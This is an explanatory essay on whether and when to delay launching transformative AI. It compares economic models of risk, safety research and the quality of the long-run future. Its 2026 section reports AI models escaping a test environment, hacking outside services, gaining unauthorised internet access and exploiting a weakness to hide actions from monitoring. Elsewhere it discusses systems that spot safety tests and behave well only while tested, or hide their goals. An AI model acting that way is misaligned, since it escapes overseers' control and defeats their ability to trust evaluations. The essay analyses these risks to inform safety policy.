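Surveys suggest that Americans value an extra year of life at about six times a year's consumption. At the start, another year of AI therefore raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of losing something worth six times a year's consumption. The expected loss is 6%, so it is worth continuing. As people get richer, they value a year of life more relative to their consumption. The planner should shut AI down when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the 10% gain. If the yearly risk is above about 1.7%, the planner should never turn AI on.

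How long it takes to reach that point depends on the curvature of utility. The table shows the results of Jones's rule for 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk.

| Curvature of utility | Years of AI | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6-fold | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3-fold | 2.4% |

The results differ so much because the curvature determines how much wealth can raise the value of a year of life. If a year of life today is worth 6, then with a curvature of 2 it can never be worth more than 7, however rich people become. Wealth alone then can't justify more than a one-in-seven chance of death, even if the alternative is no further growth. With a curvature of 3, the maximum value is 6.5 and the maximum justifiable risk is one in 13. With a curvature of 1, the value has no maximum, so enough wealth could justify almost any risk.

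We know little about how people would value consumption hundreds of times higher than today's. Houlden mentions Trammell's objection that new products could raise the ceiling. Someone with unlimited money 1,000 years ago couldn't buy antibiotics, so unlimited money is worth more now. AI might invent many more things worth buying, but that possibility doesn't justify assuming there is no ceiling.

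### How lower mortality changes the answer

Jones also considers a planner who must either launch AI permanently or never launch it. Launching is better as long as the chance of extinction is below some cut-off. If AI made consumption infinite, the cut-off would be close to 100% with a curvature of utility near 1, but much lower with a curvature of 2 or 3, unless AI also helped people live longer.

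Suppose people have a 1% chance of dying each year, and AI would halve it. Their life expectancy would rise from 100 years to 200. If they also discount their own future by 1% a year, a lifetime at a constant quality is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01) = 50 years now and 1/(0.005 + 0.01) = 67 years with AI. They should accept a risk of up to

1 − 50/67 = 25%.

Houlden gives this example to explain why Jones's cut-offs approach 25% when utility has a ceiling. Longer lives can justify a higher risk than unlimited wealth can, because people who are already comfortable gain more from extra years than from extra purchases. Without personal discounting, the cut-off in the example would be 50%, and much higher still if, as Bostrom assumes, remaining lives could grow from 40 years to 1,400.

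Population growth has a similar effect if the planner takes the total view. If AI carried a 1% yearly risk of extinction but also increased the population by 0.5% a year, the planner would treat the risk as only 0.5%. If the population grew by 1% or more, she would never have a reason to stop. Houlden notes the awkward implication that someone who reasons this way should repeatedly accept a coin flip between extinction and slightly more than double the total well-being.

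### Adding the chance to wait

A launch can pass Jones's now-or-never test and still be too early. To find the best date, we can combine his values for a year of life with the running example. Let *a* be the value of a year before the launch, *b* the value of a year after it, and *ρ* the discount rate. If we leave out ordinary deaths and other dangers, people should launch when the risk falls to

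*P* = (1 − *a*/*b*) / (1 + *r*/*ρ*).

With a curvature of 2, *a* is 6 and *b* is at most 7. At a discount rate of 1%, people should wait about 26 years, until the risk is 1.2%. With a curvature of 1 and consumption 55 times as high after the launch, *b* is 10, and they should wait about 17 years. The earlier total-view calculation gave a wait of only eight years at the same discount rate because it counted the years before the launch as worth nothing.

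These calculations exaggerate the loss from waiting because they assume that everyone gets the full gain in wealth immediately after the launch and that nobody gets any richer before it. Even with that exaggeration, lost wealth is a weak reason to rush if life is already good.

Houlden makes a similar point by adding ordinary growth to Jones's example. With a curvature just above 1, Jones's planner runs AI for 37 years. If the economy would grow by 2% a year without AI, she runs it for only 15. Jones's version makes AI look more attractive because all growth stops when the planner turns AI off.

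Houlden then lets the planner pause before turning AI on. The economy grows by 2% a year during the pause and 30% a year once AI is on. Safety research during the pause lowers AI's yearly risk from a starting level of 1%. He originally concluded that a pause was worthwhile only if the risk fell quickly and either the curvature or the discount rate was low. But in August 2025 he reported an error in the code that chose the best pauses. The code had stopped at a date that was better than the dates just before and after it, without checking whether a much later date was better still. His corrected code found worthwhile pauses that the original had missed.

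A direct calculation with Houlden's assumptions compares a planner who can pause AI with one who can't. It uses a curvature of 2, a discount rate of 1%, and a yearly risk that falls by 10% for each year of pause. Without the option to pause, the planner should run AI for only about one year. With it, she should pause for more than 20 years and then run AI for about seven, which makes the total gain from AI roughly seven times as large as it would be without the pause.

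Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach an even more cautious conclusion about launching. They compare futures in which AI takes over decision-making, from shared abundance to extinction, and find that a planner with realistic risk aversion might refuse to develop transformative AI if she couldn't reduce the extinction risk to zero. This result reverses only if utility has no upper bound. Their finding is a good reason to reject a risky launch today, but a planner who can wait also has the option of launching later, when the risk may be lower.

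Uncertainty is another reason to delay a decision that can't be undone, because waiting lets people learn more before they make it. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan notes that the United States and China are instead speeding up AI investment while acknowledging that it could lead to catastrophe. He explains this as a race in which each side fears that the other will move first. A planner who controls the date doesn't have to worry about a rival moving first.

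### When existing AI is dangerous too

Binder and Jones both assume that AI is harmless until people turn it on. But companies would probably keep using their existing models during a pause, and those models could be dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) therefore separates the danger of operating today's model from the danger of building a stronger one. During a pause, only the danger of operating today's model remains.

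In Gan's model, a short pause lowers the total risk if

*m* × *H* > *w*.

Here *m* is the share of later danger that a month of safety research removes, *H* is the danger still ahead, and *w* is the danger of using the current model for another month. Gan measures danger as a running total, so a total of *H* means the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*).

Gan bases the numbers on judgments from the AI Futures Project. At full speed, it takes 18 months to get from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that is better than top experts at almost everything. The chance of catastrophe during that time is 75%, which corresponds to *H* = 1.39. A month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later danger. A month's pause at the start therefore avoids about 0.12 of danger and adds only 0.002. Near the end, the current model is very dangerous and little of the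 transition remains, so a pause that starts after about month 16 does more harm than good.

Many experts think catastrophe is much less likely than 75%. Lowering all the dangers in the same proportion wouldn't change whether a pause is worthwhile, because *H* and *w* would both shrink. How quickly safety research reduces the danger matters much more. A fall in danger of 8.3% a month compounds to about 64% a year, compared with 10% a year in the running example.

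Slowing down can increase the risk if safety research achieves nothing. Gan considers a rule that limits the computing power used to improve AI, which extends the 18 months to 30. If safety research is useless, this rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people use dangerous models for longer without getting any better at controlling them.

A complete 12-month pause at the start, by contrast, lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if nobody learns anything. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so companies later move through the most dangerous stages faster and spend less time there. This result assumes that doubling the speed only doubles the monthly danger from new steps. If hurried companies made more mistakes at every step, the faster progress after the pause could make the pause harmful.

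A year of delay can therefore be very valuable or harmful, depending on how much danger safety research removes, which nobody has measured.

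## Estimating how much risk a delay removes, and at what stage

The running example assumes that launch risk falls by 10% a year. This rate often determines the answer, but nobody has launched transformative AI, so there is no record to check it against.

The table changes only the rate. For people alive today, it uses the basic model with a death rate that starts at 0.75% and rises with age. For the total view, it uses a 0.1% yearly risk from other dangers.

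| Yearly fall in launch risk | Fall in the first year | Best wait, people alive today | Best wait, total view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02 percentage points | launch at once | launch at once |
| 1% | 0.2 points | launch at once | 79 years |
| 10% | 2 points | about 8 years | 29 years |
| 50% | 10 points | about 4 years | 7 years |

Published rates vary as widely as those in the table. Bostrom's tables range from no progress to 99% a year, and Gan's monthly figure compounds to about 64% a year. These numbers are assumptions or expert judgments.

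Deciding whether the first year of delay is worthwhile is easier than finding the best total wait. If the initial risk is 20%, the first year is worthwhile for people alive today if it removes more than about 2.7% of that risk, and on the total view if it removes more than about 0.4%. Someone can therefore support a year's delay without knowing whether it would remove 10% or 50% of the risk, but they need some reason to think the figure isn't close to zero.

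### A year of waiting and a year of safety work

Launch risk falls because people do useful work, so it makes more sense to measure the work than the time. Let *W* be the safety work that people finish before the launch, in years of work at today's pace. In the running example, the launch risk is then

20% × 0.9^*W*.

If a one-year delay lets safety researchers carry on as before, *W* is 1 and the risk falls from 20% to 18%. If they get twice as much done, it falls to about 16%. If the delay cuts them off from the best models and they get half as much done, it falls only to 19%. If their company moves them all to product work, the risk stays at 20%.

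Hiring twice as many people may not double *W*, because new staff need training and some experiments take three months regardless of how many researchers there are. Some work also depends on access to a sufficiently capable model. Studying whether a model deceives its operators requires one capable of serious deception, though drafting a liability law doesn't.

Work counts only if people wouldn't otherwise have finished it before the launch. Lifland's six-week training delay barely postpones dangerous capabilities, so it adds only a few days to *W* unless people also do more safety work.

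### Before and after the system exists

Bostrom accounts for researchers' access to the final system by separating Phase 1, the years until a system is capable enough to launch, from Phase 2, any deliberate pause before full use. In Phase 1, researchers can study weaker systems and develop theories, but they don't know exactly how the final system will work.

He expects safety work to go fastest at the start of Phase 2, which he divides into four stages. In 2a, researchers can finally test the real system, raise its capabilities slowly while looking for failures, and use it to help with their work. In 2b, they have solved the easiest problems but still make fast progress. In 2c, progress slows to about its Phase 1 rate, and in 2d, only fundamental research or new kinds of AI design can reduce the risk further.

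The table applies the rates from one of his scenarios to a system with a 20% launch risk.

| Stage | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Launch risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 3.6 months | 70% | 13.9% |
| 2b | 1 year | 25% | 10.5% |
| 2c | 5 years | 5% | 8.1% |
| 2d | no limit | 2% | 6.6% after ten more years |

At the running example's usual rate, it would take 3.4 years to achieve what researchers achieve here in the first 3.6 months.

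For this scenario, Bostrom finds that people should launch at once if the risk is 1%, and pause for 3.6 months if it is 5%, 16 months if it is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80% or more. Each pause ends when a stage ends, because the benefit of waiting drops suddenly at that point. In reality, progress would slow more gradually, so the exact number of months means little.

His results assume a 2.5% death rate, a 3% discount rate, some risk aversion, and life that is twice as good after the launch. The 16-month pause is still the best choice at a 20% risk in the basic model, which has no discounting, risk aversion or better lives, whether the death rate is 2.5% or starts at 0.75% and rises. On the total view, with a 0.1% hazard from other dangers, the best pause is about 33 years, but the first 16 months raise the chance of a good future from 80% to 89%, and the remaining decades add less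 than three percentage points. If most of the progress comes this early, people with very different values can agree on a pause of a year or so.

The pause might also become more dangerous as it goes on. Bostrom points out that systems just short of the final one could help people make bioweapons or push countries towards war. If the death rate doubled to 5% when Phase 2 began, the best pause at a 20% risk would shrink from 16 months to less than seven.

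### When hurrying early looks best

If Phase 2 is so productive, people might do better to reach it sooner. Suppose building the system would normally take five years, during which the launch risk falls from 20% to 11.8%. If nobody can shorten those five years, the best policy in Bostrom's model is to pause for a further 3.6 months once the system is built. If people could skip them, the best policy is to build the system immediately and pause for 16 months. The launch would then come four years earlier, but at a risk of 10.5% instead of 8.2%.

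This advice depends on impatience or on a death rate that is too high. The basic model also favors skipping the whole five-year delay if 2.5% of people die each year. If the death rate starts at 0.75% and rises with age, the best plan keeps about three and a half years of the delay. Skipping all of it becomes attractive again with a 3% discount rate and life that is twice as good after the launch. On the total view, with a 0.1% hazard, people should keep all five years.

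The model also assumes that stage 2a removes the same share of the risk regardless of how much researchers have prepared. But they may spend Phase 1 inventing the tests and tools that make 2a productive. In that case, skipping Phase 1 would make 2a less productive. If researchers who had skipped it reduced the risk by only 10% a year, a 16-month pause would leave the risk at 17.4%. The launch risk would then be more than twice that of the slower plan.

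### Letting test results choose the date

In the cases so far, people knew the launch risk. In another of Bostrom's models, they have to learn about it from tests. When the system first exists, its risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, which averages 50%. Researchers run a test each time their work lowers the risk by another 20% of its value. The system's chance of failing each test equals its risk at that time.

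By the first test, safety work has lowered the average risk from 50% to 40%. Under these rules, a pass lowers people's risk estimate to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. They then decide whether to launch or continue safety work. The answer is therefore a policy for what to do after each possible set of results, rather than a launch date.

Testing helps most when it separates very dangerous systems from fairly safe ones. In the scenario with the rates from the table above, a system that starts with a 1% risk launches after an average of 1.4 years, and one that starts at 99% launches after 8.9 years. Compared with launching on the best fixed date, testing delays the average launch by 14 months and lowers the average risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. In a similar scenario where stage 2c removes 10% a year, testing makes the average launch about two years earlier and raises the average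 risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Testing is still worthwhile there because it avoids delaying fairly safe systems.

These tests have no systematic blind spot, but a real system might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Häggström similarly argues that a misaligned superintelligence might hide both its goals and its abilities, so he doesn't share Amodei's confidence that everyone would notice very powerful AI.

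Suppose half of all candidate systems are safe and half would cause a catastrophe. Safe systems always pass a safety test, and dangerous ones fail it 80% of the time. One pass then lowers the chance that a system is dangerous from 50% to 17%, and five independent passes lower it to 0.03%. If dangerous systems can spot the test and fail only 10% of the time, one pass lowers the chance only to 47%. Repeating the test won't help much if they spot it the same way every time.

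### What companies learned in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026. These pauses are some evidence of what companies do with extra time, although none came just before a launch of transformative AI.

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Staff used the pause to secure and test the research systems and to monitor more of what models were doing, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller runs continued.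 Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company had also moved resources towards safety.

Before the incident, OpenAI didn't monitor every training run in which models used tools. One result is that it now requires monitoring for all such reinforcement learning and evaluations of its more capable models. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models, so some of this safety would have cost money even without a pause.

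The security work also delayed other research. Many jobs involving Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, stayed on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems. The company moved safety and alignment jobs first, which suggests some of them had been waiting too. A pause can therefore add less to *W* than its length suggests.

OpenAI paused again on September 20, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During this pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses, which staff repaired. Training resumed on October 1, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports.

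OpenAI resumed training without live internet access and gave the current state of alignment research as one of its reasons, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. This restriction makes training safer, but we learn little from it about the risk at launch, because people who deploy transformative AI would want it to act in the outside world. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* distinguishes these research settings from those where customers use its models.

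Outsiders have confirmed little of this progress. In a trial review earlier in 2026, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the two organisations hadn't verified the fixes.

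Anthropic reported that its automated researchers mitigated all ten of the alignment failures they targeted. If AI systems can do a lot of safety research, a month's pause could soon achieve much more than a month of human work. But reducing a failure that someone has already identified is easier than finding one that nobody has noticed, and launch risk includes both.

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and it later shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after alignment tests. If new models become harder to check faster than researchers improve their methods, launch risk can rise even in a year when safety research goes well.

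This shows that companies can find and fix serious security problems within weeks, which may mean that a lot of easy work remains. It also shows how much they had missed before they paused. It doesn't tell us how much risk each year of delay would remove.

### Whether a company would stop in time

"Swift to harbor, slow to berth" is good advice only if the people who hurry to build the system then pause before using it. Bostrom says the value of testing depends on whether decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

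In the earlier example, a company that skips the five years of Phase 1 must be about 86% likely to pause later for the full 16 months to be as safe as one that takes the five years and doesn't pause. The company that skips Phase 1 launches at a 10.5% risk if it pauses and 20% if it doesn't, while the one that takes the five years launches at 11.8%.

The events of 2026 give some support to that hope. OpenAI stopped valuable training twice and shelved a model, even though it says that meeting the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI admits that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Its staff stopped after something had gone wrong, and with a superintelligent system, the first clear sign of failure might come too late.

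These pauses were also short. Even in stage 2a, a two-week pause would lower a 20% risk only to about 19.1%. A company that had just finished the most profitable product in history would have to wait more than a year while investors asked for their money and rivals were close behind.

Bostrom thinks the most attractive pause is one in which the leading company uses its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. He also says it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months. Using a three-month lead this way in stage 2a would lower a 20% risk to about 14.8%. That is well worth doing, but a 16-month pause would require competitors to stop too.

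People might also make the opposite mistake and never launch. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait a little longer. The people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer another few decades of safety work, and by the time those decades had passed, they would have been replaced by others healthy enough to prefer the same. He thinks competition would probably prevent this unless one company or international body controlled the launch date.

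### The case for slowing down early

Some preparations take longer than any likely pause in Phase 2. Suppose governments need two years to negotiate a system of AI inspections and four more to train the inspectors and test their equipment. They can't fit that into 16 months, even if the finished AI system gives them excellent advice. Basic research can also be slow, because one experiment often has to finish before anyone knows what the next should be.

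MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI which can meaningfully replace human researchers could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. They expect very rapid progress even if computing power soon stops growing and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement. At a century per decade, courts and parliaments would face ten years' worth of new technology every year. AI could help officials draft rules faster, but voters would still need time to see how the rules worked.

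That is a strong reason to prepare early, but it supports an early delay only if the preparations would otherwise be unfinished at launch and people would use the extra time to finish them. A government that isn't training inspectors now won't necessarily start because AI companies have slowed down.

An early pause may also be politically easier, because nobody yet has a finished system to give up. But Bostrom warns that people may decide an early pause was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help more. Those who warned of danger could also lose credibility if they were ignored and no catastrophe followed.

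If people will get only one year of delay, at his rates it removes much more risk if taken late. The first year of Phase 2 removes 43% of the remaining risk, as much as 5.3 years of earlier work at 10% a year. But if they already expect a 16-month pause at the end, an extra early year is better, because it removes 10% of the remaining risk while extending the pause by a year removes only 5%. The early year also reduces risk if the late pause never happens.

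### How an overhang could cancel the benefit

An early pause leaves more time for an overhang to build, because factories keep producing chips and researchers keep improving their methods. If capability jumped when the pause ended, people would have little chance to learn from intermediate systems.

*Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, explains that more computing power lets developers rely on brute force and understand less of what they build. It also makes a sudden rise in capability more likely and gives small, less careful projects a better chance. In Bostrom's most extreme case, a pause lasts until people can run superintelligence on home computers, at which point nobody could control its use.

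A small overhang wouldn't cancel the benefit of waiting. In the running example, two years of safety work lower the launch risk from 20% to 16.2%. The jump at the end would have to multiply that risk by about 1.23 to bring it back to 20%.

The jump may also be smaller than this argument suggests. Companies might buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for large training runs. Engineers learn how to build bigger systems partly by building slightly smaller ones, so they wouldn't gain some of that know-how during a complete pause. In Gan's model, the faster progress after a 12-month pause makes people safer.

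The best argument for taking overhang seriously is that most pauses are partial. Lifland's estimate suggests that companies would make up most of the time lost to a training delay if other research continued. That estimate comes from a model, though, and the pauses of 2026 were too short to test it. The possibility of an overhang is a good reason to limit chips and research along with training, or to let companies resume in small steps, but not to assume that every pause would backfire.

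### Setting a range for the rate

A single guess about the yearly rate leaves out too much detail. A better estimate divides the launch risk by cause and gives a poor, a moderate and a good result of a year's delay for each. The table does this for the running example with invented numbers.

| Cause of catastrophe | Risk today | Poor year | Middling year | Good year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI pursues goals nobody intended | 12 points | no change | −1.8 points | −4.8 points |
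| People misuse AI | 5 points | no change | −0.25 points | −1 point |
| A less careful rival launches first | 3 points | +0.6 points | no change | −0.3 points |
| Total launch risk | 20% | 20.6% | about 18% | 13.9% |

For each entry, the person making the estimate should be able to say who would do the work, which models they would use, and why they wouldn't finish it before the launch anyway. If nobody can answer, the entry should be "no change".

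The outcomes range from a 3% rise in risk to a 30% fall. If the middling year has a probability of 50% and the other two have 25% each, the expected fall is 2.4 points, far more than the 0.53 points needed to make the first year worthwhile for people alive today. But if the poor year has a probability of 75% and the good year only 5%, the expected fall is less than 0.3 points. The delay is then not worthwhile for people alive today, but it still is on the total view, which requires a fall of only about 0.08 points.

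At the end of the year, people should compare their predictions with what happened before deciding on another year. They could check whether earlier fixes still work in newer models, whether outside testers can confirm them, and whether testers are finding fewer serious failures for the same effort. Finding fewer failures is weak evidence of lower risk if the newest models are harder to monitor.

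An estimate is probably wishful if it includes no years of poor progress, or if it assumes that risk falls by the same percentage every year for decades, even though the easiest problems will be solved first. Counting papers, new staff or fixed bugs isn't enough, because a company can double all three without making a launch much safer. We should be especially suspicious when the only evidence comes from a company that wants to resume training.

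People who want to hurry can also be wishful if they assume that safety research would achieve almost nothing during a delay now but would make rapid progress in a short pause later. They could be right, because researchers would have a better system to study by then. But anyone who argues this should be able to name the experiments that have to wait for that system, and say who could stop the company building it from launching before the results come in.

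## Judging the quality of the future beyond survival

The calculations so far have mostly treated every launch that avoids catastrophe as equally good. But people could survive the launch and then live for millions of years under a government that nobody can replace, or create trillions of digital minds and treat them badly. On the total view, such a future might be worth only a small fraction of what humanity could have had.

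### Multiplying survival by quality

MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, opens a series of essays from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He calls the chance of avoiding a future worth roughly nothing "Surviving" (*S*), and the average quality of the future if people do avoid one "Flourishing" (*F*). The expected value of the future is then

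*V* = *S* × *F*.

Extinction has a value of 0. The best feasible future, which is roughly what humanity would get if almost everything went right, has a value of 1.

MacAskill illustrates this with an 80% chance of survival and a future that achieves 10% of its possible value, which he says is close to his own view. The expected value is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Making survival certain would raise it to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making the future as good as possible without changing the chance of survival would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Raising quality from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as making survival certain.

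The ratio between the two gains is *S*(1 − *F*) / [(1 − *S*)*F*], so it depends heavily on *S* and *F*. It is 361 if survival is 95% likely and quality is 5%, but only 4 if survival is 80% likely and quality is 50%.

A permanent loss of nine-tenths of humanity's potential could reasonably count as an existential catastrophe, but here it counts as a low-quality future. The calculations below include only nearly worthless futures in launch risk, so that this loss isn't counted twice.

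The figure of 36 compares the sizes of two problems, and nobody can solve either completely. In the running example, a year of waiting raises the chance of survival from 80% to 82%, and the expected value from 0.08 to 0.082. Raising quality from 10% to 10.25% would increase the expected value by the same amount. But if the delay lowered quality below about 9.76%, it would do more harm than good. Nobody can estimate the quality of the long-run future to within a quarter of a percentage point, so someone who correctly judges that a delay makes the launch safer could still be wrong that it makes the future better.

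MacAskill adds that a world that barely avoids extinction is probably poorly coordinated or governed, so its future is likely to be worse than average. If the worlds that a year's delay saves have futures worth 5% instead of 10%, the delay does half as much good. This matters less if governments agree on the delay, because their agreement is some evidence that they can cooperate.

### What it means to get only 10%

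Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, define these percentages by gambles. A future is worth 50% of the best one if getting it for certain would be as good as a coin flip between the best future and extinction. Someone who says our future is worth 10% must therefore prefer an 11% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, to our future for certain.

They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live very happy and free lives, war has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. Most people would refuse to swap this for a 60% chance of something better and a 40% chance of extinction. If most people are right to refuse, this utopia is worth at least 60% as much as the best future, and avoiding catastrophe would get humanity much closer to that best future than MacAskill thinks. The 10% figure therefore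 depends on a moral judgment as well as a forecast.

A future that achieves a low percentage of the possible value need not be miserable. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* pointed out that our world, even with all harm and pain removed, might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could.

### Why a good future might be hard to reach

Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies that accepted serious wrongs, such as slavery or the subjugation of women. These wrongs often weren't obvious at the time, even to the victims. Moorhouse and MacAskill think we are making similar mistakes now. They point to the tens of billions of farmed animals that live in misery each year, whose suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human well-being. Religious conservatives, environmentalists and socialists also think the modern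 world has gone badly wrong, though they would choose different examples.

Wealth wouldn't necessarily correct such errors. Suppose people create a trillion digital minds and treat them as software that owners may use and delete as they like. If those minds have experiences, this could be the largest injustice in history, even if every human were rich and content. Giving them full voting rights could also be a mistake, because they could copy themselves until they controlled every election. That would be a disaster if something about human values is especially important.

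In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on global problems, MacAskill said that he has no idea what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like.

People could also misuse the resources of space. If whoever reached a star system first could keep it, a few companies or governments might own nearly everything. Dividing these resources equally among everyone alive would be fairer, but some owners might waste their share or use it to do harm. Leaving the galaxies untouched would please some environmentalists, but people who want to fill them with happy lives would think it wasted almost all of their potential.

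Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be a product of several factors, so one bad mistake could destroy most of its value. Suppose a future scores 0.9 out of 1 on freedom, happiness, diversity and fairness, but only 0.1 on its treatment of digital minds. Its average score is 0.74, but the product of its scores is less than 0.07.

In their toy model, the value of the future is the product of independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth only about 0.03, while one in the top thousandth is worth about 0.48. The average would be higher if the factors were correlated, with a wise society tending to do well on everything and a foolish one badly on everything. If all five factors were always equal, the average would be about 0.17. And if the factors should be averaged instead of multiplied, one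 failure would do far less damage.

How hard it is to reach a great future also depends on how value grows with resources. On the total view, filling twice as many galaxies with happy people is twice as good, so a perfect society that stayed in the Milky Way would achieve only about one part in 20 billion of the possible value.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a great future is still hard to reach on most views where, beyond a certain point, more happy planets add very little value. If the value of the whole universe levels off, and the universe already contains vast numbers of alien civilisations, humanity's contribution is too small for the levelling-off to make much difference. If only the value that humanity adds levels off, a great future becomes easier to reach, but perhaps not by much. On some of these views, good and bad things level off separately, so a huge civilisation could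 produce enough suffering to cancel most of the good even if it spent only a tiny share of its resources on harmful things.

On the remaining views, value levels off only after the bad is subtracted from the good. Moorhouse and MacAskill find these views implausible. But someone who is sure that the common-sense utopia would be nearly as good as anything could be might reasonably keep that judgment, even if it is hard to turn into a formula. The argument that great futures are rare is much stronger for people who already accept the total view.

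### How early choices could last

A mistake matters less if later generations can correct it. Societies have abolished slavery, and people have overthrown dictators or waited for them to die. Transformative AI could make lock-in possible by removing these ways of correcting mistakes.

Past rulers depended on soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to obey. A ruler with enough AI systems to do those jobs could govern without anyone's consent. He could also order the systems to enforce his wishes after his death, and have many copies check one another for changes. A small group that controlled the first superintelligence might therefore keep power far longer than any past dynasty.

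Even if the AI does exactly what its operators want, a few people could end up in charge of everyone else. Alignment could prevent an AI takeover without preventing this, so we shouldn't treat a fall in launch risk as proof that the future will be better governed.

Settling space could lock in a bad distribution of power. Moorhouse and MacAskill think an industrial boom driven by AI could make widespread settlement possible within years or decades, and that the first settlers would capture nearly all the resources humanity could ever have. But people don't need to allocate the galaxies quickly. At the rate Ord calculated, if humanity spent a century working out fair rules, it would lose only about 300 of the 20 billion galaxies within reach.

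Some lock-in would be good, such as a permanent ban on torturing digital minds. But permanent rules are dangerous when people don't yet know which rules are right, because a generation that locked in its values before thinking them through would also lock in its mistakes.

### Whether more time would lead to better choices

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could compress a century of progress into a decade. If it does, people will have to decide within a few years who controls automated armies, what rights digital minds have, and who owns the resources of space. At ten times the normal speed, the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours.

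Moral campaigns are slow as well. British campaigners formed a society against the slave trade in 1787, but Parliament didn't vote to abolish slavery in most of the empire until 1833. If a campaign for the rights of digital minds took as long, the decade of rapid change would end before the campaign was a quarter finished. AI could help people find and test arguments more quickly, but those who profit from owning digital minds could use it to produce convincing excuses.

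Delaying the launch by five years would give people five more years to prepare, but the century of progress would still happen in the decade after it. If they instead spread that progress over 20 years, they would have twice as long to make each decision and could study real digital minds while doing so. Slowing down the period after the launch could therefore improve the quality of the outcome more than postponing the launch.

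A delay before the launch could still help with choices people can prepare for. Countries without leading AI companies could use the time to demand a say in how the technology is used, and legislatures could ban AI systems from helping anyone seize power illegally. But a year is too short to settle moral philosophy, so anyone arguing for delay should name the decisions a delay would improve.

A delay that gives more countries time to take part could also let a worse government catch up. Suppose that launching today leads to a future worth 10% of the best, but waiting a year creates a 10% chance that a more repressive country launches first, with the same launch risk but a future worth only 5%. Expected quality falls to 9.5%. The expected value of waiting is then 0.82 × 0.095, or about 0.078, compared with 0.08 for launching today, so the year of safety work isn't worthwhile. If the original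 leader also uses the year to raise the quality of its own future from 10% to 10.5%, the expected value of waiting rises to nearly 0.082, which makes the delay worthwhile.

The numbers in this example are invented, but a small chance of losing the lead to someone worse can cancel a large gain in safety. The result depends heavily on the difference between the two leaders. If both futures were worth 10%, losing the lead wouldn't lower quality at all. Someone who assumes that their own country would use superintelligence wisely will therefore find hurrying much more attractive than someone who expects any government to abuse that much power.

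A bad regime could also strengthen its position during a delay, even without catching up, by using existing AI to watch its citizens more closely and remove its opponents. A government that gained emergency powers to enforce the delay might keep them afterwards. Whether a delay improves the future therefore depends on who can use the extra time and on whether institutions are getting better or worse.

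### Whether good values would win anyway

Someone might accept that great futures are rare and still expect humanity to reach one, because people would deliberately aim for it. Future people will be richer and better educated, and AI advisers could help them notice their mistakes. If moral questions have correct answers, societies might gradually agree on them, as scientists came to agree about the age of the Earth.

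MacAskill's series takes the opposite view. People could learn the moral truth and ignore it because it was inconvenient. And if there is no moral truth independent of what people care about, thoughtful people may keep disagreeing however long they reflect.

But people may not need to agree if they can trade. Suppose most people want a comfortable life near Earth and care little about distant galaxies, while a minority wants to fill those galaxies with flourishing lives. The minority could trade some of its property near Earth for the galaxies, and both groups would get most of what they want.

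This is a good reason for hope if many people have a share of power. If one person in 100 cared about the right things, eight billion owners would include 80 million such people. If only ten people controlled everything, and their values were a random sample, there would be about a 90% chance that none of them cared. The ten might also have less reason to trade, because nobody else would own anything they needed. Since the hope that good values will win anyway depends on many people sharing power, it is a reason to prevent concentrated power before the launch.

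### Whether the effects of early choices would fade

Most empires whose rulers expected them to last forever have disappeared. If good and bad institutions will all eventually be replaced, improving them now does little for the far future. Preventing extinction could still matter enormously, because extinction is permanent.

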